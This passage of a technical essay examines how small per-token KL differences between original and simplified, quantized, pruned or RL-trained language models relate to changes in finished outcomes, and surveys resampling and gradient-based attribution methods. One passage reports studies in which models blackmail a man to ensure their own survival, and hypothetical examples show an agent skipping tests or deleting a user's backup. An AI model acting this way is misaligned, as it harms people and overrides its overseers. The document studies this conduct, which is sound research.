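On five million tokens that the smaller reasoning model had written, the adapter version and the original ranked different tokens first at 9% to 14% of positions, depending on how many features the adapters could use. The adapter version still wrote coherent answers thousands of tokens long. Like the original's, its answers were longer on harder problems, averaging about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and about 13,000 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult US high-school contest.

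The larger adapter version nearly matched the original's accuracy. As a control, Hu and colleagues retrained a network's feed-forward blocks on the same data without simplifying them. The smaller adapter version fell short of the original by about as much as this control did, so they attribute the shortfall to the training data, which came from a different reasoning model, rather than to the adapters.

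They also removed one class of features at a time from the smaller version. For each class, they measured the KL on fixed transcripts, then let the network write new answers to four sets of problems. With all features in place, the answers averaged 7,216 tokens and 55.2% were correct.

| Features removed | KL on fixed transcripts | Change in average length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
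| Reasoning | 0.053 | −4,422 tokens | −2.9 |
| Mathematics, science and code | 0.025 | −1,186 tokens | −1.7 |
| General language | 0.054 | −2,240 tokens | −2.7 |

Removing the reasoning features produced nearly the same KL as removing the general language features, but it shortened the answers by 61%, compared with 31% for the language features. The reasoning features mostly affect the probability of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", while the language features affect words such as "the". Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases, so in this experiment KL predicted accuracy well but length poorly.

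Hu and colleagues traced the hesitation words to about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total. Removing these shortened the answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four sets. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy, so the finding from the simplified network held for the original.

This was an easier problem than most, however, because the adapters account only for what the extra training changed and leave the older model's blocks untouched. There seems to be no comparable test in which SAEs or transcoders replace the full computation of a large model's layers and the network then writes thousands of tokens.

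### A different run or a different distribution?

Engineers alter models to make them cheaper or faster, and researchers know much more about how those models write. The smallest alterations come from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. In a language model, the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the software processes at once.

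*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and should give the same output every time. One of them was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the smaller reasoning model that Hu and colleagues studied. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations were zero.

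The outputs diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, while in another setup they had 46.64% and 46.65%. The KL between the two distributions is only about 0.002 nats, and random sampling would pick "know" about 3 percentage points less often. But greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it switches from "know" to "have", and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

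An alteration can change what the model writes in a given run without changing how often each outcome occurs over many runs. The AIME results are consistent with this. The exam has 30 problems, and if the model had an even chance on each, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives at most 2.2 points, and Yuan and colleagues measured 1.0. Rounding therefore seems to act much like a new random seed, and these figures give no evidence that it makes correct answers rarer.

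Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between texts and outcomes in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, which compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B's outputs in the two formats agreed on only 26.2% of tokens. But for 97.6% of the problems, both programs passed the tests or both failed.

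The results differed more on GSM8K, where one format gave a correct final answer and the other a wrong one for 19% of the problems. Two random runs of an unchanged network also disagree. If the network solves a problem with probability p, one run is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9. To know whether 19% is unusual, one would have to compare it with the disagreement between repeated runs of the original network.

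A greedy comparison of a simplified network with its original is therefore hard to interpret, because the text could differ on nearly every prompt even if the simplification changed nothing of interest. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at random and reporting the average accuracy, the average length and error bars. The exact text still matters if a researcher wants to explain a particular transcript, since a simplified network that writes something else can't show how the original produced that transcript.

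### When quantization changes the outcome

Stronger alterations do change how often outcomes occur. Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five reasoning models with random sampling. Storing everything in 8 bits, or only the weights in 4 bits, did little harm. More aggressive settings made the models both less accurate and more long-winded. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, on MATH-500:

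| Version | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ method) | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 4-bit weights and activations (FlatQuant method) | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ method) | 47.0% | 23,400 |

A fall from 85.6% to 47.0% on 500 problems is too large to be due to chance. Larger models lost less accuracy. With 3-bit AWQ weights, the average accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights fell by only 4%.

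Lotfi and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. The original model made 72 errors on MATH-500. In 19 of them, it reached the correct answer during its reasoning but didn't give it as the final answer, which they call overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 errors, and 139 of them, about half, were of this type.

They then compared the two versions' next-token distributions after identical text. The KL was highest where the quantized model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting. An average over the whole text combines both kinds of token, so it could be low even for a model that predicts every line of a calculation almost perfectly but starts over too often.

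This pattern alone doesn't show that the hesitation words cause the errors. The KL also correlated closely with the original model's uncertainty about the next token, and quantization may simply have more effect wherever several tokens are plausible. Lotfi and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of 50 hesitation words at every step. Outputs became 12% to 23% shorter on average, with accuracy mostly unchanged or better, and overthinking errors in the 3-bit AWQ model fell by up to 58%. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had no consistent effect, and lowering the scores of 50 of the tokens with the lowest KL made outputs less accurate and up to 41% longer. This is good evidence that changes at a small set of words cause much of the damage.

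### Pruned models that don't stop

Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found a failure that an obvious fixed-text test misses. They replayed the original model's correct solutions through pruned versions and measured the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped reasoning. With 60% of the weights in its main layers removed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still gave the marker a probability of 92% on MATH-500. On this test, the pruned model appeared able to stop as well as the original.

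When the pruned model had to write the solutions itself, it often didn't stop. On problems that the original model had solved, the pruned model reached the 16,384-token limit 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a version with half of the weights removed. The two finished with a wrong answer at similar rates, 5.4% and 4.5%. In 41% of the unfinished runs, the correct answer had already appeared, typically after about 2,100 tokens. Quadrupling the length limit produced almost no more correct answers.

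The pruned model fails once it starts to repeat itself, a context that the original's replayed solutions almost never include. Nguyen and colleagues labeled a paragraph repetitive if it shared much of its wording with an earlier one. On the 2025 AIME, they let each version continue from a point where the correct answer had already appeared. Another repetitive paragraph followed a repetitive one 3% of the time in the original and 33% of the time in the model with 60% of its weights removed.

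A more specific fixed-text test did detect the problem. At places where the original model had moved on to something new, Nguyen and colleagues compared its next paragraph with a copy of the previous one. In the original model, the log-probability of the copy's first 32 tokens was 15.3 nats lower than that of the new paragraph's. In the 60% pruned model, the gap was only 9.6 nats. Pruning had raised the odds of the copy relative to the new paragraph about 300-fold, though they were still small at any one place. The test works because it scores a continuation that the original model would hardly ever write. However, a researcher has to know that repetition is a risk before designing the test, and the easiest way to learn that is to let the pruned model write.

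Some damage to long outputs, however, does not build up along the way. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then retrained them on the original models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, which are scored only by comparing the probabilities of given answers, but 63% on tasks where it had to write the answer.

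Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers and asked short questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama made that token much less accurate. The model had lost some of its arithmetic ability, and this loss did not depend on small errors accumulating over a longer answer. A next-token test on arithmetic would have detected it without any free generation. When layer 24 was removed from Mistral-7B, the model instead kept generating text after a valid answer, which made the output much more repetitive but did not reduce its task scores.

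### Comparing next-token scores with finished answers

*CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for the same networks. AI coding agents had eight hours to compress a large language model to a given size, and the benchmark covered three models at two sizes each. The agents received feedback based on perplexity (e raised to the average loss), measured on 1,536-token continuations that the original model had written. The logarithm of the ratio of the compressed model's perplexity to the original's therefore estimates the average KL on the original's own output, the quantity that the chain rule for whole runs requires.

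Each compressed model then had to answer 150 questions: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 programming tasks and 50 general-knowledge questions. Of the 36 models the agents submitted, 29 passed all the checks. Six failed because they kept less than 80% of the original model's accuracy, and one failed because it ran out of time while answering.

The lowest-perplexity models, one for each of the six tasks, had an average perplexity 3.4% above the original's. This is about 0.033 nats per token, or 51 nats over a text of 1,536 tokens, which is far too large for the general bounds to guarantee anything about an outcome. But average accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, so good compression can preserve outcomes much better than the bounds guarantee.

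The score is less reliable for deciding between compressed models. These are some of the results for Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, including versions that Zhong, Li and colleagues made with a standard method or took from earlier work:

| Version | Estimated KL per token (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent, 12 GiB | 0.010 | 76.7% |
| Standard GPTQ, 12 GiB | 0.096 | 46.0% |
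| Published compressed version, 8 GiB | 0.156 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent, 8 GiB | 0.285 | 61.3% |
| Standard GPTQ, 8 GiB | 0.843 | 4.7% |

The version with the highest KL has the lowest accuracy, and the one with the lowest KL has no measurable loss of accuracy. Between these extremes, lower KL does not always go with higher accuracy. The 12 GiB version made with GPTQ has about a third of the KL of the DeepSeek agent's version, but it answered 69 questions correctly while the DeepSeek agent's version answered 92, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

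Smaller gaps mean little with so few questions, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The Sonnet agent's model probably isn't better than the original. Three successive versions of it had almost the same perplexity and answered 111, 104 and 115 questions correctly. In another case, perplexity improved while the number of correct mathematics answers dropped from 44 to 36 out of 50. This is suggestive, but *CompressionBench* includes many such comparisons, and some will look striking by chance.

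When the original models failed a programming task, they had mostly written programs that ran but gave wrong results. Models pruned by two of the agents often repeated themselves or stopped before finishing the program. A perplexity test always continues with the original's text, so the scored text never contains these loops or early endings.

Results from compressed models are only indirect evidence about models simplified for interpretability. Quantization changes nearly every weight a little, while an SAE or a circuit leaves out particular information, which may harm a long output less or more than quantization does. The next-token errors are similar in size, though. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* raise the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, and the two compressed versions of Qwen3.8 in the table with a KL in that range lost 9 and 28 percentage points of accuracy.

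## Finding the positions where a run is decided

Comparing finished runs can show that a simplification changed the outcome, but not where in the text the change arose. To find where, researchers have the model continue a run from different points and look for decisive positions, where the choice of token strongly changes the probability of an outcome.

Suppose a model has written "To find x, I will", and the next word could be "factor" or "guess". A researcher keeps the text so far, adds "factor", and lets the model finish the solution 100 times, then does the same with "guess". If 80 solutions are correct after "factor" and 30 after "guess", the position is decisive. If the alternatives were "solve" and "calculate", the two counts would probably be about equal, and the position would not be decisive.

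Write h for the text so far, w for the next token, and V(h, w) for the probability of the outcome if the model continues after h and w. Before the model draws the token, the probability of the outcome is

V(h) = Σ p(w | h) × V(h, w)

where the sum runs over all tokens w. A position is decisive if V(h, w) varies a lot among tokens that the model might plausibly write. The next-token probabilities alone don't reveal this. A model can give "so" and "therefore" equal probability at a point where the choice has no effect on the answer.

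### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues turned this idea into a systematic method. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer a question once. At every position in that answer, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from it. A second model then extracted the final answer from each continuation. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they analyzed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

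In one example, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of its response, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly every continuation from there ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Other forks are harder to understand. In a word problem about electricity whose correct answer was 21, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by".

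A statistical test for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers found at least one such change in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names. The figure was 43% for MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), 27% for GSM8K, 7% for short stories, and zero for a coin-flip puzzle.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a sampled run would reach its end without drawing a token that drastically changes the distribution of answers. The averages ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the task. These estimates may be too low, because Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability even though likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample. A few continuations can then dominate the weighted average, so chance differences between small samples may look like forks.

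### From tokens to sentences

Resampling at every sentence takes less compute than resampling at every token, because there are usually 10 to 30 times fewer sentences, as Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about their work. Researchers can also sort sentences by function. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on 10 mathematics problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If the continuations are half as long as the solution on average, analyzing one solution takes about 30 million tokens.

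They define the importance of a sentence S as

importance(S) = KL( final answers with a different sentence in place of S, final answers with S )

When the model resamples a sentence, it often writes nearly the same thing again, so the answers barely change even if the sentence is crucial. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations in which the new sentence has a clearly different meaning, as measured by a separate network that compares sentences.

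The sentences that most influenced the final answer were those that state a plan or question an earlier step. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, instead ranks sentences that carry out a calculation highest. A calculation supplies the number for the answer, but once the plan is in place, the model will usually do the same calculation anyway.

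This ranking could mislead someone testing a simplified network, because resampling explores only the choices the original network might plausibly make. The original may almost never write "7 × 8 = 54", so resampling hardly ever tries that error, but a simplified network that has lost some of its arithmetic ability could write it often.

An idea that a researcher removes can also return a few sentences later, so in *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They tested four models in a scenario where an AI agent can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove and took about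 one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that worked out a plan had more effect, so the most alarming sentence in a transcript may not be the one that decides the outcome.

They also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or overrode text it wouldn't have written, so experiments with such text can underestimate how much a position matters.

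### Influence without a decisive sentence

Some influences don't act at any particular position. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

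They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the reasoning to see how the bias built up. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. One reason may be that the model questioned itself less. It wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

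This resembles the invented agent that picked the paid tool slightly too often, and it is good evidence that many small influences can add up to a different outcome in a real model. It doesn't show that the differences between next-token distributions were tiny, since Macar and colleagues measured only the final answers. A search for decisive positions would still find little here. With 100 continuations at each point, the difference between two neighboring sentences has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so most of the individual steps would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

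### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing two networks that agree on most tokens but produce different outcomes helps show how much a few positions can matter. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers creates such pairs. The model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely. The trained model solves many more problems than the base model.

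*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained in this way. The trained models generated solutions to the 2024 AIME, and at every position the study compared the original model's next-token distribution with the trained model's. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each distribution to the midpoint between them and ranges from zero to 0.69 nats.

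The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a training method that keeps the model close to its starting point, and at more than 83% for DAPO, which allows larger changes. Yet accuracy rose from 8% to about 25% with SimpleRL and about 45% with DAPO. Meng and colleagues dropped unlikely tokens before comparing the distributions, which hides many small differences, but they found the same pattern when they compared the full distributions.

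In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared the most probable tokens of four other pairs of base and trained models on text that the base models had written for MATH-500 problems. The trained model preferred a different token at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. At those positions, its choice was nearly always among the base model's five most probable tokens, and on average it ranked about second.

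Some changes to a network are less concentrated. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to imitate written solutions instead, its predictions changed at many more positions. A simplified network may also differ from its original at many positions, as Hu and colleagues' adapter version did.

### Swapping tokens between two models

To test whether the few large differences cause the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues let one model write and gave the other control at selected positions. Wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold of between 0.03 and 0.08 nats, the second model chose the token, and the first model then continued from it. These are the results for the 2024 AIME:

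| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

On the 2025 AIME, changing an average of only 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to more than 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. Swapping tokens at random positions helped much less. Accuracy changed smoothly as Meng and colleagues allowed more swaps, so the gain doesn't depend on one crucial token in each answer.

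Akgül and colleagues report that taking the trained model's token at every disagreement reproduces its accuracy exactly. They used greedy decoding, which guarantees this match, so the result shows only how few tokens need changing. The mixed text contains the trained model's top choice at every position, including those where the two models agree, so it is identical to the text the trained model would have written alone.

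Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by sampling. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. They sampled from the base model except where the two models' most probable tokens differed, and there they inserted the trained model's token. About 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 per answer, came from the trained model. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, so the swaps recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%).

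The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered 35% of the gain alone. The later swaps contributed more. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the swaps replaced one ordinary content word with another. Only about 2% involved openings or pauses such as "Wait", the kind of word where quantized models also differ most from their originals.

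One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. The solutions fall into two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. One of the mixed answers added these to get 118. The base model's top choice was then to start a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The answer continued with a check for overlap between the families, written mostly by the base model. Both contain the pair (0, 0), so the final count was 117, which is correct.

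Adding "Wait" doesn't help everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The choice of token also mattered at the positions where the two models' top choices differed. After the same "Alright" opening, accuracy was 18.4% with the trained model's tokens at those positions and 14.7% with the base model's own top tokens.

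These experiments show that the average difference can be small even when a few large differences account for most of a change in behavior. A score based on the largest differences would detect them. But the experiments don't show that differences which are tiny at every position matter. If anything, they suggest that such differences don't matter for accuracy on these problems. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the mixed text kept the base model's distribution wherever the divergence was below the threshold, and it still matched the trained model's accuracy.

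No general guarantee explains this agreement. Meng and colleagues prove that if swaps occur wherever the KL exceeds a threshold, the total KL between the mixed runs and the trained model's runs is at most the threshold times the number of unswapped tokens. For a threshold of 0.03 nats and 1,000 unswapped tokens, the bound is 30 nats, which is far too large to rule out a change in accuracy.

Other outcomes may depend on differences that the swaps leave out. Zhang and colleagues found that the mixed text was close to the trained model in accuracy but more varied. Sets of 16 answers had on average 9.7 different openings for the mixed text and 3.2 for the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct on 67.5% of the problems for the mixed text and 61.4% for the trained model. The differences left out are not necessarily small, because the swap rule ignores any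 position where both models prefer the same token, even if one gives it 51% and the other 99%.

### Token-level scores that look for large differences

Several changes would make the usual next-token test better at finding the positions where a run is decided, without thousands of new runs for each simplified network.

**The test text should come from the models' own runs.** All three reinforcement-learning studies compared models on text that one or both of the models had written. Such text contains contexts that actually occur, and the chain rule for the KL over whole runs requires text from the original network. Text from the simplified network is also useful because it includes situations that the original rarely reaches, such as the loops that the pruned models fell into. But an average score can be misleading even on this text. *CompressionBench* used the original models' own output,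 and its scores ranked some compressed models in the wrong order.

The largest differences are worth reporting, for example with an upper quantile such as the 99th percentile, which only 1% of differences exceed. When Meng and colleagues followed a smaller model through DAPO training, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew faster than the lower ones. For SimpleRL, however, even the 95th percentile would be close to zero, because the models nearly agree at more than 98% of positions. And in a run of 10,000 tokens, 100 positions lie above the 99th percentile, so a single drastic change wouldn't move it. It would also be useful to report the average over the top 1% and the largest value in each run.

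Quantiles can also miss errors that matter. In the coding-agent example, the KL at the decisive position is only 0.016 nats, less than a tenth of the weight decomposition's average under random ablations, so it wouldn't stand out among that method's errors. With the paid tool, every choice has the same tiny KL, which no quantile can exceed, so the total over the run is a better warning. It therefore makes sense to report both the upper quantiles and the total.

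**Give more weight to uncertain positions.** The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ p(w | h) × ln p(w | h)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 nats if two tokens each have probability one half. Entropy is a good guide to where reinforcement learning changes a model. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions with the highest KL between the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. If one picks a marked and an unmarked position at random, the base model's entropy is higher at the marked one about 95% of the time.

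Akgül and colleagues used entropy to decide where to swap, taking the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy on one of the four pairs, came close on another, and recovered only part of the gain on the other two.

Selecting positions by high entropy misses some changes to confident predictions. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO made large changes both where the base model had been nearly certain and where it had been uncertain, while SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions. Simplifying a network could also damage confident predictions, for example by causing mistakes in easy arithmetic.

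Suppose the original network gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9% and the simplified one gives it 90%, with the rest on a single wrong digit. The KL is 0.10 nats and the original's entropy is 0.008 nats. In the earlier proof example, where the simplified network gives "so" a higher probability than "therefore", the KL is 0.22 nats and the original's entropy is 0.69 nats. Multiplying KL by the original's entropy makes the harmless word choice count about 200 times as much as the wrong digit. Using the larger of the two networks' entropies reduces this to about 5 times, but would still miss cases where the simplified network puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token and the original put nearly all of its probability on the right one.

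**Weight positions by their effect on the outcome.** This addresses the problem most directly. With p for the original network, q for the simplified one, and V for the probability of the outcome if the original network continues, define

δ(h) = Σ [ q(w | h) − p(w | h) ] × V(h, w)

δ is how much the simplified network changes the probability of the outcome by choosing one token before the original network takes over again. For the coding agent, V is 1 if the agent skips the test and close to 0 otherwise, so δ is about 0.019, the full increase from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. For "so" and "therefore", V is the same after both words, so δ is zero however much their probabilities differ between the two networks.

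The values of δ add up exactly. Let the simplified network write a run, and compute V after every token. V starts at the original network's overall probability of the outcome, P(A), and ends at 1 or 0, depending on whether the outcome occurred. Averaged over many runs, the final value is the simplified network's probability, Q(A). Since δ is the expected change in V at each step,

Q(A) − P(A) = Σₜ E[ δ at position t ]

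where E is the average over the simplified network's own runs.

V is hard to estimate because it takes many continuations for each plausible token at each position. A researcher can skip positions where the networks nearly agree, because δ can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions. But 10,000 skipped positions with a distance of 0.0001 each could together change the probability of the outcome by up to 1. When the effect is spread in small amounts over many positions, as in the paid-tool example, comparing finished runs is easier.

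Macar and colleagues studied how a model evaluates résumés with a design that takes less compute. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and sampled one continuation from each sentence, instead of 100. They then grouped similar sentences and, within each group, averaged the change in the probability that the model would recommend an interview. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for instance, made a rejection more likely. These averages are reliable estimates for kinds of sentences, but not for a single position in a single run.

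One could also estimate V once, on a collection of the original network's runs, and reuse it for many simplified networks. Scoring each one would then take only one pass over the collection. The result would be approximate, because the collection leaves out contexts that only the simplified network reaches.

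## Ranking internal parts by their effect on the outcome

The δ values trace an outcome through the run of a network that somebody has already simplified. Researchers who are still choosing what to leave out need a number for each internal part instead. One candidate is the part's outcome relevance, the change in the average outcome measure when they ablate the part throughout a run. With J for the average of the outcome measure over many runs,

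outcome relevance = J(original network) − J(network without the part)

In the earlier backup example, the original network deletes the user's backup in 20% of its runs. If ablating one feature lowers that to 1%, its outcome relevance for deletion is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. A negative value means the part makes the outcome rarer. We can remove a part if the absolute value stays within the error budget for that outcome. This measure follows Greenspan and colleagues' definition, with the result of a run as the observable. It is weaker than theirs because it tests only one ablation, not every possible disturbance.

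### Two features in opposite order

Suppose each run of 10,000 tokens includes both earlier examples, the 100 choices between "so" and "therefore" and the decision about whether to delete the backup. Removing a synonym feature makes the network write "so" 80% of the time instead of 50%. Removing a deletion feature lowers the probability of deletion from 0.20 to 0.01.

| Feature removed | KL over the run (nats) | Average KL per token (nats) | Outcome relevance for deletion |
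|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym feature | 22.3 | 0.0022 | 0 |
| Deletion feature | 0.43 | 0.00004 | 0.19 |

The synonym feature's average KL is about 50 times the deletion feature's, but the deletion feature ranks first by outcome relevance. A researcher who allows an average KL of 0.001 nats per token would keep the synonym feature and drop the deletion feature, which determines whether the backup survives. If the limit were instead a change of 0.05 in the probability of deletion, the researcher would do the reverse. Keeping the synonym feature is the right choice for someone studying the model's prose style.

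### From an outcome to a gradient

Directly measuring a part's effect on the outcome takes a new set of runs for each part. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 24,576 features for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model that writes about 550 tokens per answer on MATH-500. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes about 380 runs per network, so testing every feature at one layer would take about 9 million runs and 5 billion tokens. At a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about 1,200 features would look relevant by chance even if none were.

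Calculus offers a cheaper estimate. Give a part a dial α that multiplies its activity, so that α = 1 is the original network and α = 0 is the ablated one. Write P(x; α) for the probability of a run x at that setting and R(x) for the run's outcome measure. The average outcome is

J(α) = Σₓ P(x; α) × R(x)

where the sum runs over all possible runs. Turning the dial changes how likely each run is, but it doesn't change how a finished run scores, so

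dJ/dα = Σₓ [ dP(x; α)/dα ] × R(x)

Nobody can add up all possible runs. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so dP/dα equals P × d ln P/dα. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over runs that the network writes:

dJ/dα = E[ R(x) × d ln P(x; α)/dα ]

As in the chain rule for KL, the logarithm of a run's probability is a sum over its tokens:

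dJ/dα = E[ R(x) × Σₜ d ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; α)/dα ]

A researcher can compute every term on the right side of the formula. The network generates some runs, a program grades them, and backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a neural network, gives the derivatives. The grade R can be a simple pass or fail because the formula never differentiates it. One backward pass through a run gives the derivatives for all parts at once, so the same few hundred runs can be used for all 24,576 features.

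Reinforcement learning uses this formula, the policy gradient, to adjust a model's weights. (A "policy" is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.) Li, Zhang and colleagues keep the weights fixed and take the derivative with respect to the model's internal activity.

The last step reduces the noise by subtracting a constant b from R, which doesn't change the expected result. At any position the next-token probabilities add up to 1 for every α, so changing α can't make all tokens more likely, and the average of d ln p/dα over tokens sampled from the network is zero. The difference A = R − b is called the advantage. If the network solves a problem 80% of the time and b is 0.8, a correct answer counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8.

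Li, Zhang and colleagues compute the advantage within a group of three or five answers to the same question:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

With two correct answers out of five, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct answer gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, the question contributes nothing.

### Integrated Policy Gradient

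The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature's strength, while ablation reduces that strength to zero. Suppose the deletion feature shifts the log-odds of deletion in proportion to its strength, α. The gradient at full strength is then 0.51, so a straight-line estimate would put the probability of deletion after ablation at 0.20 − 0.51, which is below zero.

Integrating the gradient dJ/dα over the dial's full range, from 0 to 1, solves this because the result is exactly J(1) − J(0). For the deletion feature, the integral is 0.19. Approximating it with ten evenly spaced settings, the number Li, Zhang and colleagues use, gives 0.21.

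Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), combines this integral with the advantage. With z for the activity of the parts in the original network, z′ for a baseline (usually zero), and i for one part, the score is

IPG(i) = Σₜ (zₜ,ᵢ − z′ₜ,ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ E[ Aₜ × ∂ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; z′ₜ + α(zₜ − z′ₜ)) / ∂zₜ,ᵢ ] dα

The first factor is how far the part's activity at position t is from the baseline. The integral is the outcome's average sensitivity to that activity as it moves from the baseline to its original value. Li, Zhang and colleagues compute the score for each question, average it over the questions, and pick the highest-scoring parts.

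They present IPG as an approximation to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the pathways that produce it. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure partly by improving sleep, and mediation analysis estimates how much smaller the drop would be if the drug did not change sleep. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, an internal part to sleep, and the outcome of the run to blood pressure.

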